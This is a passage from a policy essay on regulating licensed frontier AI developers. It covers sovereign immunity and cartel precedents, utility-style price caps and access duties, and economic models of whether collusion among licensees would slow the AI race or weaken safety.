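A waiver of immunity needs to cover both lawsuits and the seizure of assets, because immunity from one is separate from immunity from the other. The CPTPP, a trade pact among Pacific countries and Britain, offers a partial model. Its members must let their courts hear civil claims against foreign state-owned companies over commercial activity in their territory. Neither the United States nor China is a member.

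The ban on government approval is the most important remedy, and it could be short: "No participating state may require, approve or encourage an agreement between licensees on prices, customers or output. An order that breaks this rule is no defence in the courts of any participating state." The treaty would need to exempt the safety limits it allows. It should also require a state that gave an illegal order to reimburse the licensee for any damages it pays, since the licensee may have had no safe way to refuse.

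Such a clause would give judges reasons that they lacked in the earlier cases. In 1981 Choy pointed to the lack of any international consensus against cartels. By 2018 about 130 countries had competition laws, and nearly all of them, including China, prohibited price fixing, according to Competition Policy International (2018). In a comity case, American courts may weigh whether a treaty covers the issue, but the Second Circuit left this factor out in 2021 because there was no such treaty. The clause's second sentence is also necessary, because the American court found that Chinese law required the cartel even though China had told the WTO that it no longer administered vitamin C exports.

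An authority that can suspend a licensee's market access doesn't have to collect money from a company whose government refuses to help. But suspending one of five equal competitors makes a cartel easier for the other four to sustain, because the discount factor they need falls from 0.80 to 0.75. It would be better for each licensee to leave a deposit outside its home country. If a licensee sold $10 billion of AI at prices 23% too high, the median overcharge for past cartels, its customers would have overpaid by about $1.9 billion. A deposit of that size would let them recover the money without shutting any licensee out of the market.

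### What governments have refused before

Fifty-three countries signed the Havana Charter in March 1948, which would have created an International Trade Organization. Its fifth chapter covered price fixing, market division, production quotas and agreements to suppress technology, by state-owned companies as well as private ones. A member could have complained to the organisation, which could then have investigated, published its findings and recommended a remedy. Each government would have acted under its own law, so the organisation itself could not have punished a cartel.

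The charter never took effect. American business groups attacked many parts of it, Congress never voted on it, and the Truman administration gave up in December 1950. Its failure alone is weak evidence about the competition chapter, but later attempts did no better. The United States opposed a similar United Nations draft in 1955, and WTO members dropped competition from their trade talks in 2004. The CPTPP has a competition chapter, but its members cannot enforce it through dispute settlement.

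Since 2000, American politicians have also tried to act alone by repeatedly introducing a bill known as NOPEC, which would let the government sue OPEC's members. In 2007 versions of it passed the House by 345 votes to 72 and the Senate by 70 to 23, but the White House opposed it, according to Fortune's *Congress Is Again Pushing a Bill That Lets the U.S. Sue OPEC* (2018). The 2023 version would have banned foreign states from acting together to limit production or set prices and removed sovereign immunity as a defence (The Lobby News' *NOPEC*), but it did not become law either.

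Opponents of the bill fear retaliation. Hart Energy's *OPEC Urges Members Lobby Against US NOPEC Bill* reports on a letter in which OPEC's secretary general warned that the bill could weaken immunity around the world and put American assets at risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) opposed the bill, arguing that existing law already allows cases about states' commercial activity.

A treaty could partly answer the objection about retaliation, because every state would accept the same exposure to lawsuits in advance, and only for AI. But American negotiators who wanted to let customers sue a Chinese state-owned licensee would have to let Chinese customers sue OpenAI in China. If neither government trusted the other's courts, a tribunal would be the more realistic choice.

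Governments have already accepted a narrow version of this. The WTO telecommunications paper obliges them to prevent anticompetitive practices by major telephone companies, and other members can bring a case if they do not. The United States brought one against Mexico, whose rules let the dominant company, Telmex, negotiate a single price that every Mexican carrier had to charge for connecting calls from abroad. In 2004 a WTO panel ruled that Mexico had broken its commitment, and that the common price was not excused by being required under Mexican law. Mexico dropped the rules that year.

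## Setting price and access obligations for licensees

Competition law can stop licensees from agreeing on a price, but it does much less about high prices that each sets independently. American law generally lets a company that gained its market position lawfully charge whatever customers will pay. Letting in new competitors is the better remedy, but if states cap the number of licensees for safety reasons, they may have to regulate them as utilities, as governments have long regulated railways, telephone companies and electricity suppliers.

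### The main tools

The oldest tool is a duty to serve every customer on equal terms. In *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, Ramzanali (2026) told the US Senate that Samuel Morse's telegraph company promised in its 1846 bylaws that "the first to come shall be first served", except in public emergencies. Connecticut extended its telegraph rules to the telephone in 1879 by adding the words "or telephone" to the statute.

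Equal treatment means little without a rule on prices, because a company can get rid of a customer by quoting an absurd one. Regulators therefore made utilities publish their prices and charge everybody the same. Sometimes they also set the prices, usually starting from the company's costs:

revenue = operating cost + allowed return × capital

Suppose a licensee spends $6 billion a year to run its business, including depreciation, and has $20 billion invested in data centres. If the regulator allows a 10% return on that investment, the licensee may collect $8 billion a year, of which $6 billion covers its expenses and $2 billion is the return. If it expects to sell 4,000 trillion tokens that year, its average price will be $2 per million.

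Under a price cap, the regulator sets a path for prices several years ahead. The cap rises with inflation and falls by a percentage, X, which reflects how much more efficient the regulator expects the company to become:

next year's price = this year's price × (1 + inflation − X)

Under a price cap, a company that cuts its costs faster than expected keeps the extra savings until the next review, so it has a reason to economise. Britain put British Telecom under such a cap in 1984, limiting the average rise in its regulated prices to 3 percentage points below inflation.

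Licensees may also compete with their own customers. A start-up that sells a coding assistant may have to buy its model from a licensee that sells one too. An access obligation would require the licensee to supply the start-up on the same terms as its own product. This is difficult because the price a licensee charges itself is only an entry in its accounts.

Suppose the licensee charges rivals $18 for a typical customer's monthly use of the model and sells its own assistant for $20 a month. A rival that matches the $20 price and spends another $5 running its assistant loses $3 per customer. If the licensee also spends $5, and serving the model costs it $8, it makes $7. To keep the rival in business, the regulator would have to lower the $18 charge or make the licensee charge at least $23 for its assistant.

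Separation avoids this problem by keeping the licensee out of the applications business. An American law of 1906 barred railways, with one exception, from carrying goods from companies in which they had a stake. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, consider separation easier to enforce than equal treatment. An inspector can easily tell whether a company is in a forbidden business, but must study its conduct closely to tell whether it favours itself.

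Narechania and Sitaraman would most like to separate cloud computing from the models and applications that run on it. Separating models from applications would be more disruptive, because OpenAI could not own both ChatGPT and the models behind it. Vipra and Korinek treat break-ups as a last resort. A treaty could start by requiring equal access and separate accounts, then order a break-up if a licensee kept breaking the rules.

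### The case for utility rules, and the objections

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that a few companies control the chips, cloud computing and models that everyone else needs, and that competition lawsuits may come too late to help the firms they harm. They propose equal access to all three, including for newcomers. They think this would increase innovation, because start-ups could build products without fearing that a supplier would favour its own.

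*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan 2026) describes a case of this kind. Windsurf, a start-up, sold a coding tool that used one of Anthropic's models by default. When reports appeared that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off its access. Anthropic's executives said they wanted to avoid helping their chief competitor, but Anthropic was also selling a rival tool, Claude Code. One case can't show how common such conduct is, but customers have few alternatives. The paper cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of spending on access to models.

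Critics reply that no leading developer can exploit its customers for long, because another will soon overtake it. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that customers may then face a "serial monopoly", in which each new leader exploits them for a few months. They add that even a short lead can grow into a lasting one.

The critics of utility rules have the stronger argument while outsiders such as open-weight developers remain in the market. Even the best open models that can run on a home computer were a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. But a regime with few licences and a low computing threshold could remove those outsiders, so the case for utility rules gets stronger as licensing gets stricter.

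Another objection is that AI changes too fast to regulate. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the industry's structure is fairly stable even though its products change quickly. That is a good answer for access rules, since a ban on favouring one's own applications does not go out of date when a new model appears. It is a weaker answer for price regulation, because a new model does make a regulated price out of date.

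Equal-price rules can also help a cartel, because a licensee that had to publish every price and offer it to all customers could not secretly undercut the others. To avoid this, the regulator could let licensees negotiate discounts with individual customers and file them confidentially. The regulator could then check for unfair treatment without revealing licensees' prices to one another.

### How quickly a regulated price goes out of date

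In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

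If a licensee's costs fell that fast, a price set at cost on 1 January would be 1.9 times cost by the end of March and 13 times cost by the end of the year. A British-style cap would have to fall by 92% a year to keep up, compared with 3% for British Telecom.

Other estimates show slower price declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given score falls five- to tenfold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, examined text and code models across the whole market, not only the cheapest at each level. Zhu found that the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%.

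The table shows how much customers would overpay on average if the regulator set the price at cost on each review date and sales were steady:

| Time between reviews | Overpayment if costs fall 13-fold a year | Overpayment if costs fall 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 178% | 28% |
| 3 months | 35% | 7% |
| 1 month | 11% | 2% |

The median overcharge in Connor's study of cartels was 23%. At Epoch AI's rate, a regulator would have to reset prices more often than every two months to leave customers better off than under a typical cartel. At Zhu's rate, resetting them every three months would be enough.

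These estimates measure prices, and costs may fall more slowly. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of AI performance fell by 66% a quarter when AI first reached that level, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies may charge a premium for a new capability until competitors arrive. If so, part of the early fall in prices reflects lower profit margins, and a regulator who mistook it for a fall in costs would set the cap too low.

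**Frequent review** is the simplest way to keep up with falling costs, but regulators work from old information. If a licensee's accounts are three months old and the review takes another three months, the new price will be 3.6 times cost on the day it takes effect, assuming costs fall at Epoch AI's rate.

**Automatic adjustment** avoids the delay. A formula based on the 13-fold estimate would cut the price by 19% every month, but actual prices fall much less evenly. Half of the decline that Zhu measured came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the market, and there was no decline from January to July 2026. If costs did not change for six months while the formula kept cutting the price, the licensee would end up selling at 28% of cost.

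The regulator could instead tie the cap to a measured index of quality and price, but licensees would have a reason to fight over how to measure quality. Zhu's estimate of the rate of decline ranged from 29% to 59% a year, depending on which benchmarks linked older and newer models and how Zhu handled errors in measuring capability. Removing six benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data changed the estimate a great deal under two of the three methods, though it hardly changed the ranking of the models.

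**Benchmarking** means capping a licensee's price at what other companies charge for the same capability. The cap falls as soon as those companies' prices do, and the licensee cannot raise it by wasting money. But the other companies have to be independent competitors. If the regulator compared five licensees only with each other, they could keep the cap high by all charging too much. Open-weight models that many companies host would be a better comparison, though only for capabilities those models already have.

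Benchmarking seems the best of the three options where outsiders exist. A regulator could leave the price of a new capability alone for about four months, roughly the time open-weight developers have needed to catch up, and then cap it at the outside price plus a margin. If the treaty has excluded outsiders, the regulator has to review prices often and accept large errors. This is a good reason to set the licensing threshold no lower than safety requires.

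A cap on the price per token also leaves licensees free to use more tokens for the same job. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen, although the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026. The regulator should check what customers pay for a set of standard tasks, such as fixing a software fault or summarising a contract.

### Paying licensees to buy too many chips

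The cost formula has another weakness. If the allowed return is higher than what the licensee pays its lenders and investors, every extra dollar of capital is profitable, whether or not customers need it:

extra profit = (allowed return − cost of capital) × capital

With an allowed return of 10% and a cost of capital of 8%, the licensee with $20 billion of data centres earns $400 million a year above its cost of capital. If it buys another $10 billion of chips and leaves them idle, that rises to $600 million. Its customers then pay $1 billion more a year for the return and, if the chips last five years, $2 billion for depreciation. Economists call this incentive to overinvest the Averch–Johnson effect, after Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson, who described it in 1962. If the allowed return is below the cost of capital, the licensee will build too little.

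Critics of American electricity regulation say it works this way in practice. According to American Affairs' *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?* (2026), the sector has hardly grown for twenty years, but utilities kept finding things, such as smart meters, to add to the capital on which they earn a return. Groundwork Collaborative, an American policy group, argues that the system rewards inefficient building. But Phenomenal World (2026) notes that in the 1950s and 1960s a guaranteed profit gave utilities the confidence to build ahead of demand, and electricity got cheaper.

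Both accounts can be right, because spare capacity is much less wasteful when demand will soon catch up with it. AI developers are short of computing power in 2026, so building some capacity ahead of demand might help their customers too.

But spare chips are more dangerous than a spare power station. A licensee could use them to train a larger model than it otherwise would, and customers would be paying it to accumulate the chips that the treaty is meant to control. The regulator should therefore approve data centres in advance and allow a return only on the chips that serve customers. Training could have a separate, fixed allowance.

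A price cap avoids the Averch–Johnson effect, because spending more does not entitle the licensee to charge more. But Vipra and Korinek warn that political pressure for lower caps can lead a company to invest too little or let quality slip. An AI developer could lower quality by quietly serving a weaker model under the same name, so the regulator would need to check quality as well as price.

### Refusing dangerous customers

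A licensee that must serve everyone cannot turn away a customer who may be building a weapon. Ramzanali and Rajan accept that a provider can legitimately refuse service, for example to terrorists, or slow it down, for example to stop spammers. In testimony, Ramzanali asks Congress to consider banning unreasonable or unjust discrimination among "similarly situated customers". A customer who has failed a security check is not similarly situated to one who has passed, so such a ban would not require a licensee to treat them alike.

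The licensee would normally decide which customers had failed safety requirements, and it might judge its competitors more harshly than others. A treaty could limit this with a clause such as: "A licensee may refuse, restrict or suspend service only on a published safety ground that it applies equally to its own products and partners. A customer's competition with the licensee, or its present or future ownership by a competitor, is not a safety ground."

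The licensee should be able to suspend a customer immediately, because waiting for permission could be disastrous. It would then have a day to send its evidence to the safety regulator, which would have a week to confirm the suspension or lift it. The customer should be told the reasons, unless sharing them would help a criminal avoid detection.

Under this clause, Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf merely to avoid helping OpenAI. If Anthropic had said that Windsurf's users were writing malicious software, it would have had to produce evidence and show that it treated Claude Code users the same way.

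Some models will be too dangerous for general sale but useful to vetted customers, such as the cyber defenders who regained access to Anthropic's Mythos. For these models, equal treatment means that every applicant can go through the same vetting, including the licensee's competitors.

If a licensee must pay $50 million for wrongly refusing a customer but nothing for serving a dangerous one, it will accept too many risky customers. A licensee that refuses a customer by honest mistake should restore the service and pay for the customer's proven losses. Fines should be reserved for refusals where the licensee's records show a commercial motive.

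Slowing a customer down is harder to detect than cutting it off. The regulator could buy the service anonymously and compare its speed with that of the licensee's own application. During a shortage of chips, even an honest licensee will have to slow someone down. If total demand is 120 units of computing power and only 100 are available, the fairest simple rule is to cut everyone by a sixth, including the licensee's own applications, with an exception for emergency services.

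### Countries without a licensee

Most countries will have no licensed developer and will depend on foreign ones. Under Belfield's proposal, an international AI agency would monitor safety and promote research, access and benefit-sharing. Countries with certified regulation could also import advanced chips. Those imports would help countries that can afford large data centres, but a general mandate to share benefits does not give a hospital the right to buy access from a licensed developer.

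The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which Belfield models the chip agreement, has a similar weakness, because it promises members "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy without fixing an amount or a price. An AI treaty could be more definite by extending the duty to serve across borders, so that a licensee would have to accept customers from every participating state on its published terms, except where the treaty restricts a listed dangerous capability.

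Access obligations would need to bind governments as well. When American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos, a duty on Anthropic alone would not have kept its foreign customers connected. A state that orders a licensee to cut off another participating country should have to name the listed danger that justifies the order. Unless the danger is immediate, the state should also give hospitals and other essential services time to switch.

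An equal-price rule could hurt poor countries. Suppose a licensee charges $2 per million tokens everywhere and spends $1 on serving them. A clinic that can afford only $1.20 goes without, even though $1.20 would more than cover the cost of serving it. The treaty should allow lower prices in poorer countries, as long as every buyer in the country can get them. The licensee would need to limit resale to keep customers in rich countries from buying at the lower price.

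*Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?* (Bryson, 2026) argues that AI companies are transnational utilities and need treaties that governments can quickly join and leave. Members would get access, and a share of the tax revenue would give them a reason to stay. Tax revenue would be more useful than chips to a country without data centres. But easy exit suits a tax agreement better than a safety agreement, because a state could leave a safety agreement just as its limits began to restrain the state's own developers.

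A country without access to licensees' models could still run open models on its own computers. These would be about a year behind the most capable models if the 2025 gap persists. Such models may be good enough for translation or tutoring, but are less likely to be good enough for defending a hospital against attackers with newer models. This fallback also depends on the treaty keeping open models legal to publish.

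## Judging whether collusion would slow the race and improve safety

Rules on price and access treat a lack of competition among licensees as a problem, but it might also help, because a developer that does not fear its rivals has less reason to hurry. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. An agreement among licensees that removed this risk might be worth the higher prices.

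The effect of collusion depends largely on what the licensees agree to do. A price agreement would still leave them free to race to build better models. An agreement on pace, such as a limit on the computing power used in each training run, would slow the race. They could also agree only on safety measures, such as tests that every model must pass before release, and compete on everything else.

### How a race leads developers to cut safety

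*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

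Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The team keeps cutting until the gain, εse/µ, equals the loss, ε/n, which happens when

s = µ/(en)

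If this is more than 1, the team takes every precaution. When µ is 2 and the teams are fully hostile, two teams each take every precaution, but five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

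| Teams and hostility | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Nobody can measure µ or e for real developers, so the percentages are only illustrations. Knowing rivals' progress increases the danger here because a leader that learns a rival is close behind will give up safety to stay ahead.

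Extra teams can reduce the danger if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. When µ is 5 and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. In that case, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The model supports a cap on licences better than it supports a price cartel. Fixing prices does not reduce the number of teams, and it reduces hostility only if the losers share in the winner's profit, as they would if rivals held shares in each other. These shareholdings, which also discourage licensees from undercutting each other, might therefore make a race safer, so a regulator that bans them may be giving up some safety for lower prices.

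A common safety minimum would help without any agreement on prices. If every team has to choose a safety level of at least 0.8, all their scores fall together and no team loses its place in the race. For five hostile teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster would drop from 60% to 20%.

### What later models change

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms make a race riskier. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and they put a larger share into speed as each new competitor joins. Above a critical number of competitors, firms keep racing towards artificial general intelligence even though they expect reaching it to do them more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that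 a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt these firms anyway, so they may as well try to win.

When there are few firms, giving each one more resources can lower the risk, because it then has enough for safety as well as speed. A treaty that capped the number of licences and kept the licensees short of chips might make them less careful.

It also matters who would suffer from a disaster. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that skips safety bears the risk itself. But an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that in that case, developers afraid of coming second may deploy early however large the damage would be, because waiting does not protect them if a rival is about to deploy anyway.

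There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. They were also more likely to keep choosing it after both players had chosen it. People in a game are a poor stand-in for companies, but an authority should probably watch the licensee in last place most closely.

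Agreements on pace get more support from theory, provided firms can see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that develop at full speed until each decides to stop for good. Further development risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, but selling what they have already built is safe. If the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop as long as the other does. When each sees immediately that the other has stopped, neither develops beyond a certain point. Both may keep going until disaster strikes if the news arrives too slowly, or if each suspects that the other would never stop.

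This result and the finding that information is dangerous concern different kinds of information. A developer that learns how capable its rival is may cut safety to stay ahead, but if it learns that the rival has stopped, it can stop too without falling behind. Inspectors could therefore confirm to other licensees that one has paused without revealing how capable its models are. Even this can backfire when trust is only moderate, because a firm that expects to hear quickly when a rival stops may wait for the rival to stop first.

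In a second model, from September 2026, firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises when the most capable model gets ahead of safety. Using the formulas in Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, one can work out when two equal firms that start level with safety would both earn more by keeping pace with it than by racing. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, they earn more by pacing when

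yearly risk of disaster ≥ (1 − g) × yearly profit growth from racing

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full racing speed. If racing raises each firm's profit by 20% a year and safety advances at half speed (g = 0.5), pacing gives up 10 percentage points of growth. It therefore pays only if racing carries at least a 10% yearly risk of disaster.

Two firms that cared only about profit would therefore choose to race at a yearly risk of 8%, even if they could make a perfectly binding agreement. They count the profits they would lose in a disaster but not the harm to everyone else. A public authority should set any limit on the licensees' pace.

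Above the threshold, firms can still race because each expects the other to. Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest models for longer, since a cheater can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Faster safety research lowers the threshold, which would fall from 10% to 4% if safety advanced at 80% of racing speed instead of 50%.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues similarly argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

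### Whether a valuable licence makes a developer careful

High profits might make licensees safer by giving them more to lose. Suppose a licence is worth $20 billion and a developer that takes a safety shortcut has a 10% chance of losing it. The expected loss is $2 billion, so the threat deters only shortcuts worth less than that.

Some shortcuts could be worth more. Anthropic's revenue rate of $65 billion a year comes to about $10.8 billion every two months. If a developer of that size released a model early and raised its revenue by 50% for two months, it would gain about $2.2 billion in profit at a 40% margin.

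Better inspection would strengthen the threat of losing a licence at less cost to customers than higher prices would. If the chance of losing a $20 billion licence rose from 10% to 30%, the expected loss would rise from $2 billion to $6 billion. At a 10% chance, the licence would have to be worth $60 billion to deter developers as much. Higher prices would also make shortcuts more tempting, because each customer that a developer won by releasing early would bring in more profit. If a price agreement doubled both the value of the licence and the gain from a shortcut, it would not make developers more careful.

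The threat of losing a licence must also be believable. If hospitals and banks depend on one of only three licensees, the authority may hesitate to shut it down.

Banking provides the best-known evidence for this argument. American deposit insurance used to charge banks the same rate regardless of risk, so a bank could take large risks and leave much of any loss to the insurer. The system worked well for decades before serious trouble began in the 1980s. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley 1990) tested the idea that growing competition had made bank charters less valuable, so that banks had less to lose and took more risks. Keeley's 1988 working paper used data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986.

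Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, report that Keeley found a link between falling charter values and greater risk. They found that the link was weaker from 1986 to 2003, even though charters had become more valuable on average. Banks held more capital by then, and regulators and investors were watching their risks more closely. This suggests that valuable licences partly make up for weak supervision and matter less once supervision improves.

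Banking is a useful comparison with AI because in both industries other people bear much of the loss. But a bank's losses are in money, and a regulator can make its owners put up more of their own money. An AI catastrophe could do far more damage than any licence is worth. The developer can lose no more than its $20 billion licence and its other assets, whether the disaster kills a hundred people or a million.

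The evidence from airlines is mixed. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Nancy Rose (1990) studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that more profitable airlines tended to have fewer accidents, especially among the smaller carriers. But the industry's accident rate kept falling after Congress opened the market in 1978. A struggling airline may well skimp on safety, but the government continued to inspect all airlines, and aircraft were improving. Airlines also make so many flights that inspectors can learn from minor incidents, whereas AI developers may not get such warnings before a catastrophe.

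Nuclear power gives less support to the idea that market pressure makes firms careless. After American states reformed their electricity markets, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared how safety changed at these reactors and at the ones that utilities kept. Safety did not get worse at the reactors that were sold, and on some measures it improved. An independent company earns nothing from a reactor while it is shut, so the company has a strong reason to prevent faults that would force a shutdown.

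Hausman's measures included fires and workers' exposure to radiation, which are far more common than meltdowns. A precaution that prevents small faults may do little against a rare disaster. An AI developer also loses less by stopping a dangerous training run than a power company loses when a reactor closes, because the developer can keep selling its older models. The nuclear result still shows that firms can face more market pressure without becoming less safe if there is still a strong inspector.

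Prices also affect when a developer wants to release a model. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a monopolist chooses the best time for society only if the ratio of the harm it would not pay for to the harm it would pay for equals the ratio of its customers' benefit to its own profit. Suppose that a disaster would cost $100 billion, of which the developer would pay $20 billion and others would bear $80 billion, and that a safe release would bring the developer $10 billion and its customers $40 billion. Both ratios are then 4. Leaving aside what the developer might learn by waiting, it would expect to gain from releasing the model if the risk of disaster were below one-third, and the threshold for society as a whole would be the same.

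Now suppose a price agreement raises the developer's gain to $15 billion and cuts the customers' gain to $30 billion. The developer would accept a risk of up to 43%, while the highest risk worth taking for society would fall to 31%. A price cartel could therefore encourage early release unless the government also increased the developer's liability.

### How fixed prices can speed up research

Fixed prices may also lead licensees to spend their extra profit on the race. Economists use the term "semicollusion" for firms colluding on one thing, such as price, while competing on another, such as research. Airlines with fixed fares similarly competed on meals and flight schedules, but competition among AI licensees could produce more powerful AI.

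Fershtman and Gandal (1994), in *Disadvantageous semicollusion*, model two firms that first invest in research to lower their production costs and then either compete or form a cartel. In the cartel, a firm with lower costs can claim a larger share of sales. Since each sale is more profitable at the cartel price, both firms invest more to win that share. Steen and Sørgard (2009), in *Semicollusion*, set out the equations, which imply that

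research under the cartel ÷ research under competition = (9λ − 4)/(8λ − 4)

where λ is the cost of research, and research means the cost reduction that a firm achieves. The ratio is always greater than 1. When λ is 2, the cartel's members do 17% more research than competitors would.

Collusion may even reduce the members' profits. When λ is 1.2 and a firm's production cost before research is half the highest price any customer would pay, the members do 21% more research and earn 16% less profit than if they had competed. This undermines the case for using high prices to make licences valuable, because the members spend the profits that were supposed to encourage caution on racing faster.

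Collusion does not always increase research. Mukherjee (2002), in *Advantageous or Disadvantageous Semi-collusion*, shows that the effect depends on how productive research is, and that colluding firms can do less of it than competitors when success is uncertain and unlikely. That exception seems a poor fit for AI in 2026, when developers were improving their models every few months.

Evidence from real cartels mostly supports the theory. Kang (2025), in *Price-Fixing Cartels and Firm Innovation*, examined all 461 cartel cases identified in the United States between 1975 and 2016, which involved 1,818 firms. Kang compared changes at colluding firms with changes at other firms over the same period, and found that colluding firms increased their research spending by 16%, their patent filings by 28% and their top-quality patents by 20%. Steen and Sørgard describe work by Günster and colleagues,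 who found that firms fined by the European Commission for price fixing between 1983 and 2004 also spent more on research in the years when they were colluding.

Such studies cover only cartels that the authorities caught, and firms may decide to collude at a time when they also have promising research to pursue. Most of the cartels' products were also far less dangerous than frontier AI. Still, the studies give no reason to expect that a price cartel would slow AI research. In the model in *R&D Cooperatives and Market Collusion* (Hinloopen, Smrkolj and Wagener, 2017), firms that collude on sales innovate faster and are less likely to abandon a technology. This is a further concern because a developer ought to be willing to abandon a dangerous line of AI research.

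A cartel can make the race worse if it divides sales according to capacity. In the 1920s Germany's coal cartel gave each member a share of output based on its capacity. The members kept expanding their mines until capacity was about 25% above the highest output of the boom. Norway's three cement producers divided their home market in the same way and built so much capacity that they had to export cement at a loss. If AI licensees divided customers according to computing power, each would have a reason to build more data centres and could use the spare chips to train larger models.

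The cement producers ended their expensive rivalry by merging in 1968. AI licensees with fixed prices might likewise want to limit research, whether or not doing so made anyone safer. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warnings that government intervention might mainly protect established firms and their profits. A slowdown can protect profits and still reduce danger, so an authority should judge the proposed limit by its likely effects rather than by the licensees' motives.

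### Other ways an agreement could reduce safety

Developers that adopt the same methods can all miss the same flaw. Suppose two safety tests each miss a flaw 10% of the time. If the tests are independent, both will miss it only 1% of the time, but two developers that use the same test will miss it 10% of the time. A safety agreement should therefore encourage developers to invent their own tests as well as require them to pass shared ones.

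Choi and colleagues find that similar technology also makes premature release more likely when the first firm to release gains a lasting advantage. Being early is worth most if the rival's model will turn out to be safe too, because the rival would otherwise take half the market. They also find that competition can cause too much delay. If the firms' own tests are poor and their technologies are similar, each may wait for the other to try its model on the public first.

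Rivals are also useful critics, because they have the skill to find dangerous behaviour in each other's models and a commercial reason to report it. Licensees that depend on one another to maintain a cartel might keep quiet. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) recommends that developers test one another's models, partly to avoid the blind spots of any one company. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tried this. Testing agreements should let each tester publish its findings, with a short delay for dangerous details.

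A group that acts together also has more power over governments. If one licensee threatens to withdraw its models over a safety rule, a country can use another licensee's models. The country would have far less choice if all five made the same threat, and officials might weaken the rule.

Finally, developers outside the group may catch up. If licensees halved their pace while open-weight developers, about four months behind, kept theirs, the outsiders would close the gap in about eight months. They might slow down too, since they learn from the leaders' models, but relying on this would be risky. A pace agreement therefore needs either to include the strongest outsiders or to limit their access to chips.

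### Which agreements have a safety case

Licensees have no convincing safety reason to fix prices. The extra profit from a price cartel may fund more capability research, and it makes an early release more tempting. Fear of losing a valuable licence could encourage some caution, but better inspection, liability and deposits would do so without overcharging customers.

The case for collusion is strongest for agreements on safety measures. Felstead lists several kinds that need not involve prices or sales, including joint testing, reports of accidents and near misses, and the exchange of safety methods. These agreements can also make it easier to limit pace later, because faster safety research reduces how much progress developers have to give up. A common minimum safety standard is more useful than a promise to share research, since the developer most likely to cut corners may have little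 to share.

An agreement to slow development is plausibly justified when the danger is serious, but a pause that competitors arrange among themselves may be illegal. A public authority should set a limit on pace according to the risk to everyone and verify that each licensee obeys it. Developers should remain free to do safety research and to compete for customers with their existing models. The limit should have an end date, and the authority should renew it only if safety researchers are using the extra time and outsiders are not taking the lead.

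## Permitting safety agreements without permitting a cartel

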